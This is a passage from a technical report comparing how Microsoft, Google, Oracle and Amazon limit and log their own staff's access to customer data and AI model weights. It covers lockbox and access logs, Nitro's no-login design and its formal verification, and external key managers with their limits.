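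Legal demands do not trigger a Microsoft lockbox request either. Google has a reason code for them, so they can appear in its log, but the log omits any access that the law forbids Google to disclose, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*. A government may therefore have obtained the data even if the log is empty. Oracle's guide does not discuss legal demands.

Staff may also see customer data by accident while repairing the platform. Microsoft gives the example of a network team that captures traffic to diagnose a fault and finds customer data in it. Microsoft does not ask for customer approval in such cases, which it says rarely expose meaningful amounts of data. It suggests customer-managed keys as further protection. Google also makes an exception for access that does not target customer data, such as a query for the average size of records in a database that many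 customers share.

Google also excludes its standard automated systems, reasoning that several people have reviewed their code. Operator Access Control covers Oracle staff who log in to type commands, but not automated tools. These exceptions are large because most operations in a modern cloud are automated. Customers must also rely on the provider's code review, which neither product lets them see.

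If Operator Access Control fails on a machine in the customer's data centre, Oracle staff travel to the site and the customer's employees escort them to the equipment. If it fails on a machine in a cloud data centre, only Oracle's own security practices govern the repair. Oracle also controls access to the racks, power units and network hardware that its cloud customers share.

### Coverage of hosted AI services

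As of June 2025, Microsoft's published list of services covered by lockbox included OpenAI, Azure AI Services and Azure AI Search. It also included virtual machines, storage and the Kubernetes service, which many companies use to run their own models. The bank in the example would therefore be covered. The list did not include Azure Machine Learning, which Microsoft uses to host other developers' models for serverless use. Customers using those models would need to ask Microsoft which entry, if any, applies.

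*Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic operates the Claude service offered through Foundry, Azure's platform for AI models, even when the service runs on Azure machines. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic processes the prompts as an independent company and that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's own reviewers. Customer Lockbox handles access requests from Microsoft engineers, so it may not cover Anthropic's staff.

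Google's main model service, formerly Vertex AI, became the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026. Access Transparency covers it, but in a list from November 2026 Google Cloud warns that staff access to customer data there "isn't always logged". According to documentation under the older name, Google Cloud does not log all staff access when a customer serves a custom-trained model from a custom container, a package of the customer's own serving software. This is the most important gap for model owners, who commonly run private weights this way.

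The same customer would get fuller coverage by renting the underlying machines. The November list includes Compute Engine (Google's virtual machines), Cloud TPU (its own AI chips) and Cloud Storage, where the weights file might be stored, all with no stated limitations. Google Cloud's *Supported services*, the list for Access Approval, also includes all three, and it includes Vertex AI with the same limitations as for the logs.

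Gemini Enterprise, the assistant that Google sells to companies, is on both lists too. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Access Transparency*, the logs don't cover staff access to search analytics, preview features or data in global stores. Customers can avoid the last of these exclusions by choosing a store restricted to a multi-region, such as the European Union. In October 2025, Google also extended its logs and approvals to data from the Gemini app, according to Devicebase's *Gemini app data now included in Access Transparency* (2025).

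Oracle's Operator Access Control does not cover any hosted AI model service or the GPU servers that Oracle rents out in its public cloud. It can protect a database that an AI system searches, but a developer who rents those servers for training or inference cannot rely on it.

### Human review of prompts

A lockbox request usually starts with a technical fault. Microsoft's staff may also read prompts, through a separate process, to check whether a customer is misusing a model.

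Software monitors use of the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts for signs of repeated abuse, and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review if it finds any. According to Microsoft, AI models and other automated tools normally do the first review and do not store the text. Text for human review goes into a separate data store, where it is separated by customer and kept in the customer's chosen region. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025) gives the retention period as up to 30 days.

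The authorised employees who read flagged text retrieve it by request ID rather than browsing the whole store. They work on secured computers. If the model is deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees are also located there.

A team manager at Microsoft approves this access, and the customer has no say in it. Microsoft does not mention a lockbox request for the review, and it excludes abuse investigations from lockbox. The bank could therefore deny access to every support engineer, and a Microsoft employee could still read one of its prompts.

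To prevent this, the bank can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which turns off the storage and the human review. Microsoft offers it to customers whose data is highly sensitive, or who have no right to let others read the data, if they meet further eligibility rules. A volunteer wrote on Microsoft Q&A in January 2026 that applicants typically need a managed enterprise contract, which would exclude many small companies.

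Automated review may continue after the opt-out. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. The customer can check the opt-out in the Azure portal, where the "ContentLogging" setting should appear as "false". This check is useful, but Microsoft's own software supplies the value.

Google Cloud may also store suspicious prompts to its own models for up to 30 days. It says Access Transparency applies to these prompts, so customers should be able to see when staff read them. It stores prompts this way only from customers who are on its standard terms and do not pay by invoice, and these customers can apply for an exemption. For open models and other companies' models on the platform, prompt logging is off by default.

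### Omitted entries

The provider runs the software that writes each of these logs, so it could access a customer's data without logging it. The customer has no independent record to check the log against. It can copy entries to its own system as they arrive, which protects them from later deletion but does not reveal access that the provider never logged.

Oracle acknowledges a version of this problem in its own guide. An engineer with full system access can block the export of audit logs from the machine. For Exadata in customers' data centres, Oracle therefore keeps a second log on the gateway servers through which its staff connect. An engineer acting alone would have to interfere with both systems to hide the access, which is much harder. Oracle runs both systems, so the second log offers no protection if the company itself wants to conceal the access.

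The providers can reply that concealing staff access would be difficult and risky for them. Microsoft says that SOC 2 audits, in which outside auditors test whether a company's security controls work as described, validate its controls on access to customer data. Oracle includes Operator Access Control in its SOC 2 programme, and it has authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services. Google Cloud runs automatic checks on its internal access records and alerts staff to suspicious entries. The engineers who want access generally do not maintain the logging system, so they would need accomplices to hide an entry.

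A provider that falsified its access logs would also risk lawsuits and the loss of customers who bought the service for those logs. This risk is a strong reason not to omit entries routinely. It is a weaker reason not to omit a single search that management considers justified, like Microsoft's 2012 search of a blogger's Hotmail account, because an audit that samples records could easily miss the omission, and liability depends on what the contract allows.

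Customers can test the log by opening a support case, approving the access and checking that the expected entries appear. This would reveal a broken or badly configured log, but not access that the provider deliberately kept out of it.

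## Amazon Nitro and Bedrock: servers designed without staff login

Microsoft, Google and Oracle let staff log in under certain conditions and record what happens when they do. Amazon chose to build the servers it rents out with no way for staff to log in. Customers therefore have no access requests to approve or session logs to read, but they have to decide whether to believe that Amazon built the servers as it describes.

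### From dom0 to Nitro

Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines and whole servers. Its early servers used Xen, an open-source hypervisor. On a Xen host, a privileged virtual machine called dom0 starts and stops customers' machines and connects them to disks and the network. It runs a full operating system that administrators can log in to. Because dom0 sets up the other machines' memory and handles their traffic, anyone who controls it can read both. The AWS engineer Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system.

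AWS launched the Nitro System in 2017 and moved most of these jobs to separate hardware. All EC2 machines introduced since the beginning of 2018 use it. AWS names three main components. Nitro Cards are Amazon-designed devices that handle the network, storage and overall control of the server, independently of the main board with its processors and memory. The Nitro Security Chip protects the server's firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, from unauthorised changes. The Nitro Hypervisor does little except divide memory and processor time among the virtual machines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) says it has no command line or remote login. Liguori adds that it has no equivalent of "root", the administrator account with full control on most servers.

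The Nitro Controller, a single card, is the only gateway between the server and the control planes for EC2, network disks and private networks, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor waits for instructions from the Controller, which waits for authenticated commands from the EC2 control plane and never opens an outgoing connection. If the hypervisor tried to initiate communication, AWS would treat this as a sign of a firmware flaw or a break-in and alert an operator.

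When a customer rents a whole server, it runs without the Nitro Hypervisor, and the Controller manages the main board through a private connection to the board's management chip. On other servers, staff may be able to reach the management chip over the data centre's network.

The servers also encrypt their local disks. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* states that the keys exist only inside a hardware module that staff cannot access, with a separate key for each customer and disk. The module destroys the key when the customer's machine stops.

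### Repairing a faulty host

If a host running a customer's model keeps failing, an AWS operator has to use commands to deal with it. *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) describes how these commands work. It is the Spanish edition of a review by NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy.

The operator first obtains a token, a digital pass that records who they are and what they may do. It works only for the machines it was issued for and soon expires. A quota limits how many machines the operator can affect in a given period, which protects against mistakes and sabotage.

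The operator then sends a command, for example to reset the host. Other systems have already checked the permission, but the host checks it again before acting. AWS logs the request immediately, even if the token is invalid. AWS also monitors for unusual patterns, and an internal team regularly tests this monitoring by imitating attackers.

If the reset fails, the operator cannot log in to investigate. AWS can take the host out of service, and its terms allow it to terminate or replace a customer's machine when hardware fails. The customer restarts on another host and reloads the weights from storage. Anything that existed only on the old host's local disk is lost because the disk's key is gone. A technician can then replace the broken part. AWS does not let storage drives leave its data centres until staff have destroyed them or wiped them to a US government standard.

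AWS acknowledges that its operators occasionally can't debug a subtle problem on the production machine. At the customer's request, they then work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. AWS accepts this inconvenience as a tradeoff of the design, and says it therefore has to test its systems more thoroughly before release.

Google keeps an emergency route around its controls, but Redford and Kuan report that Nitro's design prohibits one. It also prohibits running arbitrary commands, giving one machine its own software version, and moving a customer's data to another machine or environment. A malicious operator could still interrupt service, though Redford and Kuan compare the worst damage to that of a small hardware failure.

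### NCC Group's review

AWS hired NCC Group to examine these claims. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, dates the start of the engagement to the last quarter of 2022, and NCC Group published the result on 3 May 2023. AWS had made seven claims about its production hosts:

1. No employee of the cloud provider can log in to the host.
2. No administrative command can access customer content on the host.
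3. No employee can access customer content on the host's own disks or on encrypted network disks.
4. No employee can access encrypted data travelling over the network.
5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs access to these commands.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software that an authorised deployment service installs, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

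The reviewers found that the architecture fully supported all seven and had no gaps that would compromise them. They concluded that operators can interact with the hosts only through the administrative commands, which other employees cannot use.

They based these conclusions mainly on interviews and documents. They interviewed several of Nitro's senior engineers, including the lead engineer, and spent several weeks, spread over months, on discussion and analysis. AWS showed them internal design documents, including a detailed description of the controls against operator access, which they read on an AWS system without making copies. AWS staff also shared their screens.

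The reviewers did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation of individual components in depth. The review did not cover the cards, the software on them, the firmware, the hypervisor, the wider EC2 control plane or the physical security of the data centres. Redford and Kuan state that they cannot confirm that what AWS told them is accurate or that the implementation matches the design. Their conclusions apply to the system as AWS presented it at the time.

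The review is therefore good evidence that the design makes sense, because experienced outsiders questioned the engineers at length and found no forgotten maintenance account or hidden exception. The review is much weaker evidence about the machines in the data centres, because a programming error or a deliberate addition to the firmware could exist without appearing in any design document. Wilson states in 2026 slides for AWS that the review affirmed all of Nitro's security claims, which is accurate only if the claims concern the design.

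Redford and Kuan also argue that AWS employees have no reason to want customers' data, and that accessing it would go against the company's business goals. This is convincing for most business records, but less so for the weights of a leading AI model, which a competitor or a foreign government might pay an employee to copy.

### The promise in the service terms

AWS (2023) added the main claims to its service terms in the same month, so they now apply to every customer. In section 96 of the version dated 11 May 2026, AWS promises that its personnel "do not have access to Your Content on AWS Nitro System EC2 instances". It says they have no technical means to read, copy, extract or modify that content on the machine or on an encrypted network disk attached to it. It also promises to log all use of the administrative commands.

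An AI developer who rents EC2 machines and loads its own weights onto them can rely on this clause, because the weights are its content. The promise does not cover unencrypted network disks, which customers can still choose to use. In a separate clause, AWS promises not to use customers' content, or usage data linked to their accounts, to compete with their products.

These promises give customers a legal claim if AWS breaks them, and they make it risky for AWS to add a staff login later without disclosing it. But a customer would first have to discover the breach, and the terms don't help much, since EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to the servers.

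### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since tried to provide stronger evidence about part of the software. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that runs beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls access to customers' virtual machines. AWS made it generally available in June 2026.

The engine's main tool is a set of tables that the processor uses to translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into locations in physical memory. A program can't read a location that the tables don't map for it. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine controls these tables and so separates virtual machines from each other and from the hypervisor. The rest of the hypervisor can't read a customer's memory directly and has to send the engine requests, known as hypercalls, through a restricted interface. A flaw in most of the hypervisor's code should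 therefore no longer expose prompts or weights.

AWS used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. Testing can check only some of the situations a program may meet, while a proof covers all those that the specification describes. The AWS engineer Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists the properties that AWS proved:

- Confidentiality: no unauthorised party can read a virtual machine's private data.
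- Integrity: no unauthorised party can change that data.
- Functional correctness: each verified hypercall does what its specification requires.
- Absence of runtime errors: the program never reaches a state in which it crashes.
- Memory safety: the program never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using.

According to Mulligan, the confidentiality proof concerns two states of a host that differ only in the private data of one virtual machine. An observer outside that machine can't tell the two states apart, and the proof shows that this remains true after any sequence of the operations it covers. The observer therefore learns nothing about the private data, except what the virtual machine is permitted to release.

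AWS proved integrity, meaning that an operation on one virtual machine does not change the private state of any other. It also proved that the operations always finish.

To make this possible, AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. It then described the meaning of that code in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 in 2026, according to Wilson's slides for the latter figure. An ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, according to AWS's *Isabelle/HOL*.

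AWS used other tools for the parts of the engine, such as locks, that coordinate processors running at the same time. One of these tools is Verus, which automatically checks Rust code against a mathematical specification (Parno, 2026, *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*).

Published descriptions differ on how much of the engine the proofs cover. Mulligan wrote in 2025 that AWS had proved correct behaviour "for all operations". Saidi later wrote that the verification covers only the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that AWS intends to extend it to the engine's other major security components. Saidi's narrower description is safer to rely on because it accompanied the product's general release.

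The proofs also depend on the assumptions that the Rust compiler translates the program correctly and that the processor behaves as AWS modeled it. They would not cover a processor flaw that leaked memory.

The engine runs on machines with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. InfoQ (2026), citing The New Stack, reports that these are the first machines in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation in production. The June announcement covered only Graviton5-based machines, but most large AI models run on accelerators. AWS still uses Nitro in its accelerator servers. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Nvidia servers AWS launched on 1 December 2026 have seventh-generation Nitro cards. A developer who rents these servers gets Nitro's restrictions on staff, but the proofs of isolation may not apply.

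Where the engine does run, it makes it harder for a rogue programmer to add code that copies customers' memory. That code would have to go into a small program that colleagues can review closely, and if it were in the verified part, the proof should fail. The proof is a safeguard only if AWS rechecks it before each release and refuses to deploy a version that fails. AWS says it will maintain the proofs as it adds features.

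Outsiders can examine some of this work. AWS has published its general verification tools as open source, and PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) announced a hands-on tutorial for programming-language researchers. In June 2026 AWS also planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, so they could check whether the specification describes the protection customers expect. Customers would also need attestation to know that a particular server runs the same code.

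### Mantle and Bedrock

AWS controls both the machine and the serving software on Bedrock, so a server without a staff login provides only part of the protection. Staff might still be able to log in to the operating system above the hypervisor or change the program that handles the prompts.

AWS addressed this with Mantle, the engine that runs models for Bedrock. In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (23 December 2025), AWS claims to have excluded any technical means for its operators to access customer data. Operators cannot sign in to the underlying machines because AWS installed none of the usual remote login tools in Mantle. AWS instead manages the service through automation and restricted commands.

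The claim depends on three further measures. The customer's prompt stays encrypted until it reaches Mantle. AWS must sign and verify every update to the inference software before deploying it. Mantle uses attestation from NitroTPM, a Nitro component, to establish that its machines run the approved software in a locked-down environment.

AWS offers the same attestation feature to EC2 customers, who can build machine images that shut out even their own administrators, as AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains. The post describing AWS's use of attestation for Mantle gives Bedrock customers no way to check the result before sending a prompt. NCC Group's review doesn't help much with this because it covered the Nitro servers and appeared more than two years before the post.

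#### Prompts

AWS says that no operator from AWS, the customer or the model's developer can access prompts or outputs inside Mantle. It names both as examples of customer data.

It is less clear how much of Bedrock AWS still applies the claim to. Customers can send requests to two Bedrock addresses, only one of which has "mantle" in its name. In August 2026, AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* stated that both ran on the Mantle engine, and that all Bedrock models therefore had zero operator access. The November version, titled *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, repeats that both use the engine but omits the statement about operator access. The omission may be only an edit and doesn't prove that the design changed.

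Mantle's design also doesn't prevent AWS from keeping copies of prompts elsewhere. AWS requires retention and possible human review for the Claude Fable models, which is compatible with the claim of "zero operator access" if reviewers read copies stored outside Mantle. Customers of these models therefore can't conclude from that claim that no AWS employee will ever read their prompts.

#### Weights

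AWS does not make the same explicit promise about a model owner's weights, such as Anthropic's weights for Claude. The Mantle post mentions weights only once, in stating that the services that handle them and run inference have signed attestation records. That statement concerns the software on the machines and doesn't rule out an employee obtaining the weights.

Most of the protection for prompts should also protect weights while the model is running, because both are in the memory of the same machines and an operator who cannot log in can read neither. Wilson's slides list keeping inputs and model weights from operators as a requirement for AI inference, so AWS evidently has weights in mind.

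The post doesn't explain who can change permissions on a model's weight files, or use the files' keys, while the weights are in storage or being loaded. AWS's contracts with model developers may settle these points, but other customers can't see them. In 2025 this uncertainty contributed to a public dispute over whether Nitro protects Claude's weights from Amazon.

AWS promises in section 96 of its service terms to protect the customer's content on EC2 machines, but the section does not mention Bedrock, where AWS runs the models in its own accounts. A developer who rents EC2 machines directly therefore has a clearer public promise about its weights than one who supplies a model to Bedrock.

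### Firmware and the people who control it

Nitro's restrictions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, which Amazon employees write, sign and deploy. A new version could add a command that reads memory. Customers would probably not notice the update, since AWS can upgrade systems in the background without affecting customers, which Liguori presents as an advantage.

AWS's main reply is that no employee can do this alone. Colleagues must approve changes, a deployment service installs the software, and hosts reject it if it is unsigned. Redford and Kuan concluded that these procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from introducing unauthorised functions. AWS has also applied formal methods to early boot firmware and to the part of the Controller that receives commands, according to Wilson (2026).

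These protections are strong against a rogue employee. Like Google's, they are weaker against colluding staff and don't prevent management from authorising a different version of the software. AWS claims that its zero-access services protect data from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". That is plausible if someone pressures an operator, who has no command that would reveal the data, but less certain if someone pressures the company, which can change the software.

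### The control plane

Nitro's restrictions on the host do not prevent access through the control plane, where someone could change the permissions on stored weights without touching the server. NCC Group did not assess the EC2 control plane as a whole.

AWS replies that it has no master key that would let one of its services access a customer's resources in another. To act for a customer, a service must present cryptographic proof that the customer authorised the operation. AWS calls this Forward Access Sessions, and records the resulting actions in a log that the customer can read. AWS also lists its key management service among the systems that its operators cannot access.

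This should prevent an ordinary AWS employee from granting themselves a customer's permissions. It does not help if an attacker has taken over the customer's administrator account, because the system would treat the attacker's request as authorised. Customers must also trust that AWS built the authorisation check correctly, as they must with the host software.

Support engineers have separate roles. AWS says that these roles cannot access customer data, and that customers can see what the roles permit, disable them and read a log of their use.

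### Attacks on the hardware

A technician with physical access to a server does not need an administrative command to attack it. The NCC review did not cover physical security, including how well the start-up checks and cards would withstand such an attack.

AWS protects its data centres mainly with guards and procedures. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict controls at the perimeter and at building entrances. Staff must specify which layer of the data centre they need to enter, and their permission is temporary. AWS also says its systems support permanent encryption for storage, networks and memory, often in two or more layers. This would make a stolen drive or memory module much less useful. In that statement, AWS doesn't specifically mention the memory of AI accelerators or the connections between them, where weights may be in plaintext.

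### Services outside the claim

AWS makes the zero-access claim for many, but not all, of its core services. Its examples are EC2, the key service, Lambda (which runs short programs on demand), a container management service, and the messaging service Wickr. The list doesn't include S3, the storage service where many customers keep their weights files. For S3, AWS instead points to encryption and says it cannot use a customer's keys without the customer's authorisation.

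Elsewhere, AWS relies on controls like those Google uses internally, such as temporary access and approval by more than one person for sensitive operations. AWS can trace every action to an individual, because operators have no shared accounts. Programs on the servers quickly send log entries to a central system run by a separate security team, which gets an alert if one of those programs stops.

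These arrangements make it hard for one employee to read data secretly, but they allow some employees access when a task requires it. A developer who keeps weights in S3 and runs them on EC2 therefore relies on AWS's permissions and key controls to protect the stored copy, and on Nitro's design to protect the copy in memory.

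## External key managers: encryption keys held outside the cloud

A developer who stores weights in Amazon's S3 usually relies on an encryption key held in Amazon's key service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also let customers keep their encryption keys on equipment outside the cloud, so provider staff can't decrypt the stored file unless that equipment answers a request. Oracle's *How External KMS Works* describes a similar service for Oracle's storage and databases.

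### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption is the usual two-key scheme for stored weights. A data key encrypts the file, and a second key, which AWS calls the root key, encrypts the data key. AWS compares the scheme to an envelope containing both the encrypted data and the encrypted data key.

The cloud stores a file encrypted with a data key, along with a copy of the data key encrypted with a root key. To read the file, a program first asks the holder of the root key to decrypt the data key, which is called unwrapping it. The program can then decrypt the file with the data key and no longer needs the root key.

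The root key usually stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that unwraps data keys and returns only the unwrapped keys. A data key is typically 256 bits, so the HSM does the same small amount of work whether the key encrypts a one-page document or a huge model. Disabling the root key blocks any new attempt to unwrap the data keys it protects.

### Who controls the root key

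By default, the provider creates the root key and decides when its systems may use it.

With a customer-managed key, the customer chooses which accounts and services may use the root key and can disable it, but the key stays in the provider's key service. Microsoft 365's Customer Key, which covers stored conversations with the Copilot assistant, works this way. The customer authorises Microsoft's services to use the keys for tasks such as search indexing and malware scanning, and Microsoft also keeps its own "availability key" for the same data. An earlier version of Microsoft's guide said this encryption "isn't designed to block Microsoft personnel from accessing your data". The current version omits that sentence, but Microsoft's services still use the keys.

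Azure's Managed HSM is stricter. Although the hardware remains in Microsoft's data centres, each customer gets a dedicated group of HSM partitions and generates the secret needed to recover them. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* states that no Microsoft operator can read the keys, even with physical access to the host.

A customer-held key is kept in a system the provider does not control, such as an HSM in the customer's own building. *The cloud trust paradox* (Chuvakin and Lee, 2021), written for Google, argues that few situations require this, but that the data in those cases is typically very important. Some customers pay a specialist company to run the system, and then have to trust that company's staff.

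### One request to Google's External Key Manager

With Google's Cloud External Key Manager, Google Cloud never receives the customer's external key. It stores only the key's address and contacts the external system each time it needs to use the key. Google's key service first encrypts the data key, D, with its own key, G. The external key, X, then encrypts the result, so the cloud stores E(X, E(G, D)). Decrypting D requires both keys, so the customer can't decrypt the file outside Google Cloud.

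With an external key alone, a customer can only allow all decryption requests or block them all. In GCP Podcast's *Assured Workloads with Key Access Justifications with Bryce Buffaloe and Seth Denney*, Buffaloe, a Google product manager, describes customers who thought an external key was enough. When Google asked how they would stop the provider from decrypting their data, their only answer was to unplug the key manager, which would also stop their own service. After a large German bank raised the issue of control over its data, Google developed Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason to every request to use the key.

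Suppose an AI company keeps its weights on an encrypted disk, and starts a virtual machine to serve the model:

1. Google's disk service sends the encrypted data key to Google's key service.
2. Google's systems add a code for the reason. Here it is CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS, meaning that the customer's own account is doing something its permissions allow.
3. The key service sends the encrypted data key and the code to the company's external manager.
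4. The manager compares the code with a rule that the company wrote in advance. The rule allows it, so the manager removes the outer layer of encryption, logs the request and returns the result.
5. Google's key service removes the inner layer, and the machine can read the disk.

If a Google engineer later tries to read a copy of the disk to investigate a fault, the attempt triggers a request with a different code, GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE. The company's rule does not allow that code, so the key manager automatically refuses the request and the copy stays encrypted. According to Denney, the technical lead for the product, rules like this let customers allow their own operations and some automated background work but refuse all access by Google employees, even for legitimate support.

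Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* explains what customers lose by refusing some common reasons:

| Stated reason | Typical use | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-initiated access | The customer's own programs and users | The customer's service becomes unavailable |
| Google-initiated system operation | Automated indexing, caching and backup | The customer's service becomes unavailable |
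| Customer-initiated support | Staff working on the customer's ticket | Google may be unable to resolve the few tickets that require sensitive data |
| Google-initiated service | Staff debugging or repairing a system | Lower reliability and slower recovery from outages |

Other codes cover abuse reviews, production alerts and legal demands for data.

Google also anticipates that someone might take over a customer's account and pose as the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*, the code for customer access changes to a "modified" version if, within the past seven days, a Google administrator has reset the customer's most powerful account or an emergency operation by Google has touched something in the same project or folder. A customer can refuse requests with the modified code, but this could stop its own service for a week after a genuine reset.

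Key Access Justifications works only with Assured Workloads, Google's set of controls for regulated customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, only some sovereign versions let an external manager enforce the rule. In other versions, Google's key service enforces it, or the customer only gets a log of the reasons. Customers also need to write the rule themselves. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*, a manual for one of the two supported brands of key manager, describes defaults that allow every client and every supported reason.

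### Vague and false reasons

Some codes reveal little about who wants the data. If a technical problem prevents Google from generating a precise reason, it may send CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING instead. That code can mean that the customer is using its own data, or that Google staff are providing support or protecting a system's reliability. Google recommends allowing it because refusing could cause an outage, but a customer who does so may allow some of the staff access that the rest of the rule was meant to refuse. Two other codes mean that no reason is available, either because of an error or because a service does not fully support the feature.

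The manager also can't check whether a precise reason is true. When Google announced the product, *Key Access Justifications* (Valente, 2019) described an "integrity commitment", Google's promise to protect the accuracy of the reasons and the controls. Google's internal code reviews should make it hard for one engineer to falsify the reason codes, but the customer has to rely on Google's promise that the company itself won't falsify them.

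The customer does gain an independent record. Google can omit an entry from its own access log, but it can't unwrap a data key without sending a request to the external manager, which the customer can set to log every request. If several requests arrive on a night when the customer started no machines, the customer can investigate, whatever reasons Google attached to them. The record shows each use of the root key, but not what anyone did with the data afterwards.

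### Amazon's External Key Store

AWS announced its External Key Store in November 2022. As with Google, AWS first encrypts the data key with a key of its own, then sends it out for a second layer of encryption. AWS's *External key stores* explains that AWS never contacts the customer's HSM directly. The customer runs a proxy program that receives AWS's requests and translates them for their brand of HSM. The store works with AWS services that support customer-managed keys for symmetric encryption (where the same key encrypts and decrypts), and this should include Bedrock's custom models.

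Each request identifies the AWS account or service requesting the key. The customer can therefore set the proxy to accept, for example, only requests from the program that serves the model. AWS does not describe any equivalent of Google's reason codes.

Microsoft points out that, in external key stores generally, the proxy can verify that a request came from the cloud's key service but may be unable to tell whether the key service should have accepted it. An attacker who controlled the key service could send improper requests that looked genuine. AWS's information about the caller helps the proxy detect ordinary mistakes and stolen accounts, but it helps less if AWS's key service is compromised, because that service supplies the information.

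Requiring several people to approve each unwrapping would be safer, but cloud services use keys too often for that. Customers can still require several people to approve rarer operations, such as creating a key or restoring one from a backup.

### Microsoft's two products

Microsoft's Double Key Encryption protects Office documents and emails by encrypting them before they reach the cloud. The Office program on the user's computer uses a key from the customer's own key server to encrypt the part of the file that controls access to its contents, then encrypts that part again with a key from Azure. Decrypting the document requires both keys and also happens on the user's computer.

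Microsoft's servers can store such a document but can't process its contents. Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* lists Copilot, content search, legal discovery tools and the web versions of Office among the services that do not work with these files. Microsoft intends the product for the most sensitive 5 percent or so of an organisation's data. Double Key Encryption gives stronger protection against provider staff than Google's or Amazon's product because the provider's servers never need the decrypted document. It can't protect model weights that Azure has to run, since Azure would need to decrypt them.

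In July 2026 Microsoft opened a preview of a service closer to Amazon's and Google's. Customers need Microsoft's permission to join. An Azure service that needs a data key sends a request to Managed HSM, which forwards it to the customer's proxy and HSM and returns the response. The preview protects only data at rest.

*EKM (External Key Management)*, documentation from Eviden, which sells a compatible key manager, gives a sample request to the proxy. The sample includes identifiers for the request and for the group of hardware security modules that sent it, but not the reason for the request. Customers can match these identifiers to Azure's logs afterwards, but to refuse access by Azure staff while allowing their own, they would need other information about the request.

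### One terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

A developer might keep its one-trillion-parameter model on an encrypted AWS network disk and hold the root key in an external key store. At one byte per parameter, the model file would be about one terabyte.

When the developer attaches the disk to a machine, the external manager unwraps one 32-byte data key. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* explains that the decrypted data key then stays in the temporary memory of a single Nitro Card while the disk is in use. The machine reads the disk through that card. At ten gigabits per second, loading the terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes. The whole model is then decrypted in the machine's memory and can answer prompts for weeks without another request to the developer's key manager.

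If the developer suspects someone at the provider and disables the external key, the model keeps running. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* confirms that disabling the key has no immediate effect on the machine or the disk, because the card already has the data key. When the developer detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the card, and later attempts to attach the disk fail. Even then, the weights stay in memory until the process stops. The developer therefore also has to shut down the machine, and depends on the provider's control plane to do it.

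The external key protects stored copies. An employee who took a snapshot of the disk, or a thief who stole a drive, could not read the data without the key manager. Nobody can quietly decrypt an old copy months later, because that would require a new request to the key manager. If the developer destroys the external key, even forgotten backups become permanently unreadable.

An external key manager does not protect the running model. Staff who can read a server's memory through the hypervisor could copy the weights without using the key. They could also copy the decrypted 32-byte data key and use it to decrypt a stolen copy of the disk at any time. Google states the same limit for Key Access Justifications, which governs only the transition from stored data to data in use. Protecting the running model requires protecting the memory itself, and some systems release the key only to software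 that the hardware has attested.

### Outages and delay

External keys make a customer's cloud services depend on the customer's own equipment. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* states that the external manager must answer each call from a Google service within 150 milliseconds. Azure's limit is 250 milliseconds, according to Securosys' *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*, and AWS warns of failures when delays exceed about 250 milliseconds. AWS advises customers to place the equipment close enough for a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less.

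These delays should hardly affect individual prompts, since the model needs the key only when it loads. An outage is more serious because the developer could not replace a copy of the model that crashed or add more to meet demand, though copies already running would continue. Features that store conversations use keys more often and might fail sooner.

Google recommends at least two independent copies of the key manager, each with at least three machines. A customer who uses one of Google's multi-region locations needs two copies in each of two places, or 12 machines. An AWS product manager warned customers that they would be running a vital connection themselves, through "a very fragile path". If the customer loses the external key, neither Google nor AWS can recover the data.

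AWS expects the risks of outages and delay to outweigh the security benefits of external keys for most workloads. Microsoft recommends its external key feature, which is in preview, only where rules require keys to be held outside the cloud. Microsoft also argues that moving the key creates new insiders, because the customer's own staff need passwords to administer the HSM. The HSM's backups may be stored with the secret that decrypts them, and anyone who takes over the proxy may be able to use every key behind it.

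Both companies sell the alternative they recommend, but the argument is reasonable. A small AI firm without specialist staff may protect its keys less well than Amazon would. A developer with very valuable weights and its own secure facilities has more to gain, especially from a record of key use that the provider can't edit.

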